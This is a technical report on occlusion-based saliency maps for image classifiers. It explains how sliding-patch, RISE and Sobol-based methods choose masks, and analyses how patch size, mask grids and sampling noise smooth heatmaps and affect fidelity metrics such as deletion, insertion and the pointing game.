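# Occlusion-based saliency maps: how masks are chosen and what smoothness does to fidelity

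## What an occlusion heatmap measures and how it is scored

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "fork", "greyhound" or "soup bowl". When the classifier is a large neural network, nobody can tell from its weights why a given photograph got a given score. One way to investigate is occlusion, in which a researcher hides part of the photograph, runs the classifier again, records how much the score changes, and repeats this for other parts. The recorded changes are drawn over the photograph as colours to make an occlusion heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map. The heatmap is an array with one number per pixel, which is meant to measure how much that pixel mattered. People use such maps to catch models that are right for the wrong reason. In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) give the example of a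 model that might call a biopsy malignant because of a smudge on the slide.

A classifier might give a photograph of a laid table the label "fork" with probability 0.80. Forks and plates usually appear together, so the model could have learned to rely on either. To test this, we can cover the fork with a grey patch and run the model again, then uncover the fork and do the same with the plate. If the probability falls to 0.25 without the fork but only to 0.70 without the plate (these numbers are invented), the model's prediction for this photograph depended mostly on the fork and a little on the plate.

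On real photographs, heatmaps can differ widely from one method to another. Cooper and colleagues drew heatmaps of one photograph for the class "fork" with their own method, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), and a range of others. HiPe and two methods that read the network's internal state picked out the fork. The rest did not, including two that, like HiPe, hide parts of the image. Cooper and colleagues chose the picture because the maps varied so much, so it can't show how often this happens. Still, the differences between the maps must come from how each method works.

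### The basic score

Write *x* for the photograph and *f*(*x*) for the one output under study, here the probability of "fork". A mask *m* gives each pixel a value between 1 (fully visible) and 0 (fully hidden). The fill *b* is whatever shows where the mask is 0: flat grey, black, a blurred copy of the photograph. The altered image is then, pixel by pixel,

*x*ₘ = *m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · *b*

and one run of the model on one such image is a query. For a mask that hides a region *R*, the basic occlusion score is

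*s*(*R*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *R* hidden).

In the invented example, the fork scores 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 and the plate scores 0.10. Scores can also be negative. If covering the tablecloth raised the probability to 0.84, the tablecloth would score −0.04. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) interpret a negative value as evidence against the class, because removing that region raises the model's probability for the class.

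A heatmap depends on whether *f* is a class's raw score or its probability. A classifier usually computes a raw score for every class and then converts these into probabilities that sum to one, so the probability of "fork" can rise merely because "plate" has lost support. Zintgraf and colleagues show the effect on a photograph whose three highest-scoring classes were three kinds of elephant. The heatmaps for the raw scores looked much alike, since the same features mark all three kinds, but the heatmaps for the probabilities differed because of the ears. The size of the score also depends on the scale used. Zintgraf and colleagues measure the change in base-2 log odds, which gives 3.6 for a drop from 0.99 to 0.89 but only 0.6 for a drop from 0.55 to 0.45, although the basic score is 0.10 in both cases.

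### Four choices behind every map

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fitted 26 explanation methods into one scheme with three parts: how a method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it condenses the results. Their scheme starts from a given list of features. A photograph comes with no such list, only with pixels, and somebody has to decide which pixels to hide together and which of the very many combinations to try. Once *f* is fixed, then, an occlusion heatmap rests on four choices:

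- the regions that the method hides;
- the order or sampling, meaning which masks it tries and in what sequence;
- the fill;
- the rule that turns the model's outputs into pixel scores.

The table lists these choices for four methods. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed random masks, and Meaningful Perturbation searches for a single mask with a strong effect on the output.

| Method | Regions | Order or sampling | Fill | Rule for pixel scores |
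|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | squares of one size | every position in turn | grey or zero | drop in output, averaged where patches overlap |
| RISE | cells of a coarse grid, enlarged with soft edges | thousands of random combinations | zero | average output over masks, weighted by how visible each leaves the pixel |
| HiPe | overlapping squares that halve in size | large squares first, then only inside high-scoring regions | mean colour of the region | sum of the drops in output |
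| Meaningful Perturbation | whatever pattern the search settles on | step-by-step adjustment of one mask | blur | the mask itself |

Most entries could be swapped between rows. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing the parts of existing ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method of this general kind makes assumptions, and that a heatmap has meaning only relative to the choices behind it. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

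Almost no method hides pixels one at a time, partly because doing so takes so many queries. A 224 × 224 image, the size that Petsiuk and colleagues used, has 50,176 pixels and would need one query for each. Their sliding-patch comparison, which moves a 64 × 64 square in steps of 8, needs 441 queries if the square stays inside the image. Testing combinations would take far more queries, since there are 2^50,176 ways to switch single pixels on and off, compared with 2^49 (about 560 trillion) for the 7 × 7 grid from which RISE draws its masks. Nobody can run either set in full, but a modest sample covers the smaller one much better.

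Results from occluding single pixels are also hard to use. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that removing one pixel had a measurable effect on a network's classification, but they could make little sense of which pixels had positive values and which had negative ones. Petsiuk and colleagues warn of adversarial effects, where a slight change in pixel values greatly changes the output. Zintgraf and colleagues found that larger windows gave smoother maps that were easier to read, but that very large windows made the maps blurry. They chose 10 × 10 pixels as a good compromise for everyday photographs.

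Computing the basic score requires only feeding images to the network and reading its outputs, so the literature calls occlusion a black-box or model-agnostic approach. Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. They compute the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which is how fast *f* would change if the pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass gives this for all pixels, so gradient methods are much faster. In the timings of Cooper and colleagues, a plain gradient map took 0.06 seconds per image and RISE took about 25. But slightly changing a pixel can have a different effect from removing it. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes saturation, in which a unit of the network has reached its limit and a slight change to its input does nothing. The gradient method then marks that input as unimportant, even if removing it completely would matter.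 Meaningful Perturbation combines the two approaches, since it hides pixels but uses gradients to find its mask.

### Smooth maps and stable maps

When a method hides pixels in blocks, neighbouring pixels share much of their score, so the heatmap is spatially smooth, meaning that values change gradually from one pixel to the next. Total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, measures this and is low for a smooth map. Stability is a separate property, which a method has if a small change to the photograph causes only a small change in the heatmap.

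A simple edge filter, which marks places where brightness jumps between neighbouring pixels, is stable but not spatially smooth. It outputs thin bright lines on black, so its total variation is high, but faint noise in the photograph barely moves the lines. A method that finds the highest-scoring patch and draws one broad, soft blob around it produces smooth maps but is unstable. If two patches at opposite corners score 0.301 and 0.300, noise too faint to see can reverse their order and move the blob across the picture.

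There is at least an argument connecting stability to accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace many tests of explanations to the assumption that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs also uses similar reasoning. If so, explanations that differ widely between two near-identical inputs with the same output cannot both be right. The assumption may fail for a particular network, and then an accurate heatmap should change between such inputs. No comparable argument supports spatial smoothness, because a model need not give neighbouring pixels similar weight.

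### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well a heatmap shows what the model responds to. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They make the same objection to tests that compare explanations with human-made labels, since those labels encode what a model *should* rely on.

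An implausible map may therefore be accurate. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A faithful heatmap would mark the road, but a test that compares the map with the car's outline would count this as an error. Cooper and colleagues make the same point with a microwave that helps a model recognise a fridge. The point also applies to their fork, because a map that misses the fork is wrong only if the network used it, and one has to hide the fork and look at the output to find out.

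A heatmap can also look sensible without reflecting how the model works, and this error is easier to overlook. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps from several gradient-based methods with the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the model, and found them strikingly similar. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and the maps from one method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. When they trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, the same method still highlighted most of the digit, which a viewer could easily take for a sensible explanation. An occlusion heatmap cannot be independent of the model in quite this way, because every score comes from querying the model, but it can still mislead if the fill or the size of the regions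 drives the result.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise judging fidelity by degree, for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than as all or nothing, because a heatmap reduces a complicated computation to one number per pixel and always loses something. Nobody can observe the ground truth directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that, for language models, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

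### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two proxies that need no human labels. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels in steps, starting with those that have the highest heatmap values, and queries the model after each step. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output against the fraction of pixels removed. If the heatmap gives the highest values to the pixels the model responds to, the output drops sharply early on and the area is small, so a lower score is better.

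Suppose the fork and the plate each fill a fifth of the photograph. Heatmap A ranks the fork's pixels first, and heatmap B ranks the plate's first. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Pixels removed | Output with heatmap A | Output with heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

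Each step is a strip of width 0.2, and its height is the average of the outputs at its two ends. For heatmap A the heights are 0.525, 0.20, 0.125, 0.075 and 0.05, which add up to 0.975, so the deletion score is 0.2 × 0.975 = 0.195. The same calculation for heatmap B gives 0.425. The score depends only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels. Doubling every value in heatmap A would leave its score at 0.195, and smoothing can change the score only by changing the order in which pixels are deleted.

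The insertion score reverses the deletion procedure. One starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, restores the original pixels from the highest-scored down, and takes the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues prefer a blurred start to a plain one because the classifier may mistake an oval region restored on an empty canvas for a balloon. For deletion they set pixels to a constant, since a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. On ImageNet photographs, with ResNet50, the four methods they compared had deletion scores between 0.108 and 0.142 and insertion scores between 0.66 and 0.73. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out maps tend to do well on insertion and sharp ones on deletion, so the two scores can favour different maps.

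The balloon is one example of a wider problem. Most photographs with pieces blanked out are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the images in the model's training set. The model's output on such an image may reflect how unusual the image is rather than what is missing from it.

The pointing game, which comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses human labels. A heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the labelled object and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of hits for each object class, averaged over the classes. The original version allows a margin of 15 pixels around the object, to be fairer to coarse maps. Because photographers tend to put things in the middle, accuracy needs to be compared with that of a rule that always points at the centre of the image. This rule scores 69.5% on the VOC07 test photographs and 42.6% on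 a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one object of another class in view.

In the same experiments, a light blur slightly improved agreement with human labels for three methods whose maps were sparse and noisy. This doesn't show whether the blurred maps described the network any better. Blurring a heatmap or hiding larger patches moves some of the fork's score onto the plate beside it, where it may not belong. It also averages out the erratic effects of single pixels, which may have been noise. When does smoothing make a heatmap describe the model less accurately, and when does it help?

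## The sliding patch and the blur it builds in

The simplest occlusion method slides a square across the photograph, which always smooths the heatmap. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to test whether a network that labels photographs correctly does so by recognising the object or by guessing from its surroundings. Their eight-layer network had learned 1,000 classes from ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs. They moved a grey square across the whole photograph and ran the network at each position.

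At each position, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class, the label with the highest probability, and the total activity in one feature map of the fifth layer. A feature map is a grid of values inside the network that marks where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. They chose the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

In the first of three example photographs, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped significantly when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label changed to "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. In the second, the strongest feature map responded to text on a car, but the probability of the correct class, "car wheel", depended most on the wheel. In the third, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on an Afghan hound. Part of a picture can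 therefore strongly activate a feature map but have little effect on the output.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects and is highly sensitive to local structure, rather than relying only on the broad scene. Three photographs can show that a network can work this way, but not how often it does. In the Pomeranian example, some of the drop may come from "tennis ball" gaining probability once the face was covered. The paper does not give the size of the square or how far it moved each time. Both affect the map, so readers cannot reproduce the maps exactly from the text.

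### The algorithm and its cost

The distance between one position of the square and the next is the stride. With a patch *k* pixels wide, the usual procedure today is:

1. Run the model on the intact photograph and store the output.
2. Place the patch in the top left corner, run the model, and store the drop in the output.
3. Move the patch by one stride and repeat, row by row, until it has covered the whole photograph.
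4. Give each pixel the average of the drops from all the patches that covered it.

Zeiler and Fergus did not do step 4. Their maps show the probability itself for each position of the square, so low values mark the places that matter. The averaging appears in later software such as Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework. Captum requires a stride no larger than the patch, because otherwise strips of the photograph would never be hidden. If the last patch in a row runs over the edge, Captum cuts it short.

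The division in step 4 matters because some pixels lie under more patches than others. This happens at the borders, and everywhere if the stride does not divide the patch width evenly, as noted in the documentation for XAITK-Saliency's *SlidingWindow*. With that tool's default window of 50 pixels and stride of 20, a pixel away from the border lies under two or three windows along each axis, so between four and nine in all. Adding up the drops without dividing would make this unevenness appear as a grid in the heatmap.

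Captum's source code calculates the number of positions along one side as (image width − patch width) / stride, rounded up, plus 1. For a 224-pixel image, a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 8, this gives 208 / 8 + 1 = 27 positions, and 27 × 27 = 729 queries. A stride of 1 gives 209 positions along each side and 43,681 queries, about 60 times as many. Larger images also need more queries. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) used the same patch size and a stride of 8 on 448-pixel images, which takes 3,025 queries per image. The number of queries need not grow with the number of classes, since each query returns the scores for all of them and one sweep can supply a heatmap for "fork" and another for "plate".

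### Where the blur comes from

What follows is original arithmetic and not a published result. Take a single row of pixels and suppose that the model's output is simply a sum, in which pixel *j* contributes an amount *c*(*j*) when it is visible and nothing when it is hidden. A patch that starts at pixel *p* then has the score

*s*(*p*) = *c*(*p*) + *c*(*p* + 1) + … + *c*(*p* + *k* − 1).

This is a box sum, meaning that it adds up the contributions in a window and gives them all equal weight. At a stride of 1, a pixel *i* away from the border lies under *k* patches, and step 4 averages their scores. That is a second box. To see what the two boxes do together, consider how a pixel at distance *d* from pixel *i* can affect the heat at *i*. It does so only through patches that cover both pixels, and of the *k* patches over pixel *i*, *k* − |*d*| also cover the other one. The heat is therefore

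*h*(*i*) = sum over *d* of (1 − |*d*| / *k*) · *c*(*i* + *d*), for |*d*| < *k*.

The weights form a triangular filter, falling linearly from 1 at the pixel to 0 at distance *k*. In a two-dimensional image, the horizontal and vertical weights multiply. With a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 1, one pixel's contribution spreads over a square 31 pixels wide.

For example, a patch three cells wide has six possible positions on a row of eight cells. In case A, all the evidence is in cell 4. In case B, cell 4 counts for the class and cell 5 counts equally against it.

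| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: score of the patch centred here | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| A: heat after averaging | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: true contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: score of the patch centred here | – | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | – |
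| B: heat after averaging | 0 | +1/2 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/2 | 0 |

The patch scores in case A form a plateau that doesn't distinguish cell 4 from its neighbours. Averaging widens the bright area but puts the peak correctly at cell 4. Cells 2 and 6 are both two cells away from the evidence, but cell 2 gets a heat of 1/2 and cell 6 gets 1/3. This is because cell 2 is near the border and lies under only two patches, while cell 6 lies under three, and in each case one of those patches covers cell 4.

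The heats in case A add up to 3 1/6, although the total evidence is 1. This is an example of occlusion's lack of completeness, which Sarpong and Commey record in their table of axioms. Completeness means that the pixel scores add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the fill. Without it, one can compare heats within a map but cannot read them as shares of the output.

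Case B is worse. The heats of the two cells that matter shrink from +1 and −1 to +1/3 and −1/3, because most patches that cover one also cover the other, and the two contributions cancel. Because of the border, the highest heat falls on cell 2, which contributes nothing. In a longer row, there would be three cells at +1/3 followed by three at −1/3, with no peak. If the contributions instead run +1, −1, 0, +1, −1, 0, +1, −1, every patch of three adds up to zero and the heatmap is blank. No other way of averaging could recover this pattern, since the six patch scores are the only data and all of them are zero.

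The heatmap is thus smooth even when the contributions change abruptly from pixel to pixel. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) observe that gradient maps vary more from pixel to pixel than maps made by covering parts of the image with grey squares. The squares would produce this kind of difference even if both methods measured the same underlying contributions, so the smoothness is not evidence that the occlusion maps are more accurate.

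A real network's output is not a sum of separate pixel contributions. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) accounts for this by expanding the output into a Taylor series, in which some terms belong to one pixel and others to several pixels jointly. It proves that a patch's score contains the separate terms of all the pixels inside it, which is the box sum again, plus the joint terms that involve them. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) points out that patch occlusion can therefore credit a pixel with a joint effect in which it has no part. For example, if two tines of a fork matter only as a pair, a piece of tablecloth under the same patch also gets credit for the pair.

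### What the patch size trades

If the output were a sum, the best patch would be a single pixel, which would return every contribution with no blur. Larger patches make sense only because networks combine pixels. Suppose that cells 3, 4 and 5 of the row show a fork, and that the output is 1 if at least two of them are visible and 0 otherwise. A patch of one cell then scores zero everywhere, so the heatmap misses the fork. A patch of three scores 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so it finds the fork. But these are the same six scores as in case A, so the finished heatmaps are identical and don't show whether the network needs cell 4 or any two of the three cells.

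A small patch may not change the output if the network responds to something that survives small holes, and in that case a larger patch improves fidelity. But a large patch cannot show where the evidence lies within its width, so it reduces fidelity when contributions differ over that distance. Even a large patch may change nothing if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the photograph.

Published advice on patch size rests mostly on how the maps look. Ancona and colleagues mapped one photograph using grey squares of several sizes, and the main subject stood out only with the larger ones. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a widely used gradient-based method, shows occlusion maps for "tiger cat" made with squares 10 to 90 pixels wide, and describes 35 as a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. Neither comparison measures fidelity. PyTorch's *Model Interpretability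 using Captum* gives a more useful rule, to make the patch large enough to change how the object looks, and uses 45 pixels. *Occlusion sensitivity*, a page in the manual for the Xplique library, says that small patches and strides can require an enormous number of queries, while very large ones may not be accurate enough.

The next table applies Captum's counting rule to a 224-pixel image for several of these settings. The last column gives the width over which averaging spreads the contribution of one pixel away from the border.

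| Setting | Patch | Stride | Queries | Spread in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xplique's example | 10 | 2 | 11,664 | 18 |
| *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* | 16 | 8 | 729 | 24 |
| The same patch at the smallest stride | 16 | 1 | 43,681 | 31 |
| PyTorch's tutorial | 45 | 9 | 441 | 81 |
| XAITK-Saliency's default | 50 | 20 | 100 | 70 or 90 |

A smaller stride does not narrow the blur. At a stride of 8, the 16-pixel patch produces a mosaic of 8 × 8 blocks, each with a single value. At a stride of 1, the blocks become a gradual slope and the peak can fall on a particular pixel, but each contribution spreads slightly further. PyTorch's tutorial correctly describes a smaller stride as more fine-grained and slower, but only a smaller patch lets the map separate two pieces of evidence that are closer together than the current patch is wide. The same patch size also has to suit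 the whole photograph, including both the thin fork and the broad plate. HiPe avoids this restriction by varying the size within one map.

### The sliding patch since 2013

Researchers still compare new methods with sliding-window occlusion. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) compares its heatmaps with those of four established methods, including sliding-window occlusion. It is the only one of the four that hides parts of the image.

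Others have tried to improve how each patch is scored. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2024), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, start from the problem that a photograph with a hole in it is out-of-distribution. Networks do see rotated, shifted and recoloured photographs during training, because developers routinely use these alterations to add variety. The method, OSA-DAS, applies such alterations to the intact photograph and to each occluded copy. For every resulting image it takes the feature vector, the list of numbers that the network computes just before it scores the classes. It then finds the few directions that capture most of the vectors from the intact photograph, and does the same for each occluded copy. The wider the angles between the two sets of directions, the higher the patch's score.

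This multiplies the number of queries. With ten alterations, 729 patches would take 7,300. To use fewer patches, Valois and colleagues choose where to place them using the network's gradient and discard those that overlap too much, so the method needs access to the network's internals. The score also measures how far the network's features move, regardless of class, so it cannot separate the evidence for "fork" from the evidence for "plate".

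Valois and colleagues report that OSA-DAS outperformed commonly used methods on ImageNet, and they describe its heatmaps as concise and smooth. Some of that smoothness again comes from the patches. OSA-DAS also adds up these scores without dividing by the number of patches that cover each pixel. Because the gradient steers patches towards certain places, pixels there can get higher totals merely because more patches cover them, although discarding overlapping patches limits this effect. The alterations are made after the occlusion, so every altered copy still has an occluded region.

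## RISE and random masks

The sliding patch hides one region at a time, so it misses evidence if similar evidence elsewhere in the photograph is enough for the network. RISE hides about half of the photograph at once, using thousands of random patterns in turn. A pixel scores high if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues demonstrated the method on a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet50 network had also detected a cow. The heatmaps showed that the network recognised only the white sheep and mistook the black one for a cow, possibly because its training set contained few black sheep.

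### The algorithm

For a 224 × 224 photograph, the original settings give these steps:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new value a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The hard borders between cells become gradual slopes.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random position, which shifts the pattern by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
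4. Multiply the photograph by this mask. This sets the hidden pixels to zero and dims those on the slopes.
5. Run the model on the result and store the output.
6. After *N* masks, multiply each mask by its output, add up the products, and divide by *N* times the average mask value, which is 1/2.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose interpolation because it adds no sharp edges to the altered image and makes the heatmap smooth. Whether soft edges also improve fidelity needs a separate test.

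Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet. RISE had the best deletion and insertion scores, LIME came second, and the sliding patch had the worst. LIME also draws random masks, but over superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels of similar colour. In the pointing game with the VGG16 network, RISE beat four methods that use the network's internals, scoring 87.3% on VOC07 against 80.0% for the next best. With ResNet50, the comparison included a fifth such method, and RISE came third of six.

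Researchers still use RISE as a reference. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) studied four types of network that sort semiconductor wafers by defect pattern. Explanation methods matched to each network's design had deletion scores from 0.211 to 0.525, while RISE scored about 0.1 on all four. The test removed pixels by setting them to zero, as the original RISE does, which may favour RISE. When they were replaced with a blur instead, the order of the four network types reversed.

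### What the average means

Suppose for now that the masks have no soft edges, so each pixel is either visible or hidden. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel *i* as the expected output over all the masks that leave it visible:

*S*(*i*) = E[ *f*(*m* · *x*) | *m*(*i*) = 1 ].

This expectation is a sum over masks, in which each output counts in proportion to the probability of its mask, given that pixel *i* is visible. That probability is *P*(*m*) / *P*(*m*(*i*) = 1) for masks that show the pixel and zero for the rest. Multiplying by *m*(*i*), which is 1 or 0, covers both cases. For the same reason, *P*(*m*(*i*) = 1) equals the average mask value E[*m*(*i*)], so

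*S*(*i*) = (1 / E[*m*(*i*)]) · sum over *m* of *f*(*m* · *x*) · *m*(*i*) · *P*(*m*).

RISE estimates this sum from *N* random masks, which gives the formula in step 6:

*S*(*i*) ≈ (1 / (*N* · E[*m*(*i*)])) · sum over *k* of *f*(*m*ₖ · *x*) · *m*ₖ(*i*).

Covert and colleagues note that RISE's score for a pixel is the model's mean output with that pixel included, but only if one ignores the enlargement of the mask grid. Enlargement gives the masks soft edges, so the score is an average over all masks, weighted by how visible each one leaves the pixel.

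A pixel with no effect does not score zero. If *p* is the chance that a pixel is visible, the definition can be rearranged to give

*S*(*i*) = average output over all masks + (1 − *p*) · (average output with *i* visible − average output with *i* hidden).

The first term is the same for every pixel, so only the differences within a map are informative. The second term shows that RISE ranks pixels by how much revealing each one raises the output, on average, when a random half of the photograph is hidden.

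The row of eight cells from the sliding-patch examples shows the benefit of hiding several cells at once, as RISE does. The table gives the exact RISE scores when each cell is visible half the time, calculated for this report.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence in cell 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output 1 if two of cells 3, 4 and 5 are visible | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
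| Cell 4 counts for the class, cell 5 against | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A patch three cells wide produced identical heatmaps for the first two models, and a patch one cell wide missed the evidence in the second entirely. RISE produces different heatmaps for the first two models, and for the third it gives the right cell the highest score. This works here because each mask cell is as small as the evidence, but on a photograph a mask cell covers a much larger area.

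### Why the grid sets the finest detail

Stretching 7 cells over 256 pixels makes each cell about 37 pixels wide. If the output is a sum of separate pixel contributions, as in the sliding-patch calculation, we can work out how far RISE spreads each one. A pixel's contribution spreads to another pixel to the extent that random masks tend to show or hide the two together. Nearby pixels are nearly always shown or hidden together, while pixels more than two cells apart never depend on the same grid value.

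The resulting filter is bell-shaped. Ignoring the photograph's borders and treating the random shift as a full cell, it falls to half its height about 0.7 cells from the pixel and to zero at two cells. With the original settings, the bell is about 53 pixels wide at half its height. A patch sliding at stride 1 has a triangular filter that is as wide at half its height as the patch itself, so RISE blurs about as much as a 53-pixel patch. Two equal contributions on the same row merge into a single peak if they are less than about 49 pixels apart.

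Using more masks cannot separate the effects of nearby regions, because the blur is part of the average being estimated. Only a finer grid can separate them, but it makes each cell's effect smaller and harder to detect. If a fork fills one cell, halving the cell width divides it among four cells, each with perhaps a quarter of the effect. Detecting an effect a quarter as large against the same noise takes 16 times as many masks.

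In his master's thesis, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) found this trade-off in practice. Grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave maps that settled quickly but were coarse. Grids with more than 12 cells per side gave noisy maps unless he used over 10,000 masks. Small cells also make it less likely that a single mask hides or shows a whole feature.

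### Sampling noise looks smooth too

The error of an average over *N* independent draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Going from 4,000 masks to 8,000 therefore cuts the error by 29%, and halving the error takes four times as many masks.

Some of the noise comes from chance differences in how often the masks leave each pixel visible, regardless of the photograph. If a model outputs 0.5 for every image, its true RISE map is flat, but among 100 random masks one pixel might be visible in 55 and another in 45. Step 6 divides both totals by the expected count of 50, so the first pixel gets a heat of 0.55 and the second 0.45. With 8,000 hard-edged masks, the typical error from this source is about 0.006. Dividing each pixel's total by its actual count would remove this error.

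A viewer may not recognise this noise, because the heatmap is a weighted sum of smooth masks and so is smooth whatever the weights. Errors appear as soft blotches about as wide as the cells and look much like real evidence. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) credits RISE's soft masks with "smooth, noise-free saliency maps", but soft masks guarantee only the smoothness. Petsiuk and colleagues show failures in which RISE finds the important features but leaves noise in the background. They saw noise especially with objects of varying sizes, and attribute it partly to using only a sample of the masks.

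The RISE paper also repeated its tests three times with new masks. The average insertion score with ResNet50 varied by only 0.0006. Pointing game results varied similarly little, which the paper took as a sign of robustness to the random masks. But each of these scores is an average over many photographs, so it can stay steady while the heatmap of any one photograph changes from run to run.

### A fixed number of masks

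RISE uses a fixed number of masks and does not check whether the map has settled. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number by experiment for each network, 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and used it for every photograph. A photograph of a lone bird against the sky gets as many masks as one of a crowded table, although the noise may be negligible in one map and severe in the other. A user could add a check, for instance by making one map from each half of the masks and adding masks until the two maps agree.

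The amount of computation matters on large images. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) list the thousands of queries that RISE-style methods need per tissue slide among the main practical limits of masking in that field.

Comparing RISE heatmaps made from independent sets of random masks shows how much of a map is repeatable. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on Aurora, a weather-forecasting model whose "images" are maps of quantities such as humidity or temperature. The correlation between two heatmaps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024, so even the larger sets produced maps that differed considerably.

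A simple noise model reproduces both correlations. If a heatmap made from *N* masks is the true map plus noise whose variance falls as 1/*N*, two independent heatmaps should correlate at *N* / (*N* + *N*₀), where *N*₀ is the number of masks at which the noise and the true map have equal variance. The correlation at 1,024 masks gives an *N*₀ of about 480, which predicts a correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks. Under this model, a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks and 0.95 about 9,000.

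These numbers do not carry over directly to photographs. Koprolin and colleagues used only two sets of masks on a few forecasts and call their checks preliminary. Their grid had 18 × 36 cells, 13 times as many as the original RISE, so it needed more masks. They also changed the scoring by fitting the slope of the output against visibility at each location, which removes the constant background and the counting noise that comes with it. The original formula would probably have done worse with the same masks.

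Koprolin and colleagues also report the correlation between early and late versions of the same map, which rose from about 0.30 to 1.00 as masks accumulated. This is a weaker check because the two versions share masks and therefore errors.

### Sobol sequences and output variance

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, changed both how RISE draws its masks and how it scores them. They draw masks from a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that covers the space of possible masks evenly, whereas independent random draws leave clumps and gaps. Their grid has 11 × 11 cells, and each cell can take any value between 0 and 1, so a mask can also dim a region.

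Each cell's score is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance in the output that involves the cell, alone or with others. To estimate it, the method takes a mask, gives only one of its 121 cells a new value, and squares the change in the output. It averages these squares over 32 starting masks and divides by twice the variance of the output. Doing this for all cells takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 queries, about half of RISE's 8,000.

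On ResNet50V2, Fel and colleagues' method had a deletion score of 0.121, against 0.127 for RISE (lower is better). Most of the improvement came within the first 1,968 queries, which gave 0.123, compared with 0.151 for 492 queries. When they counted only each cell's separate effect, without its interactions with other cells, the score worsened to 0.170.

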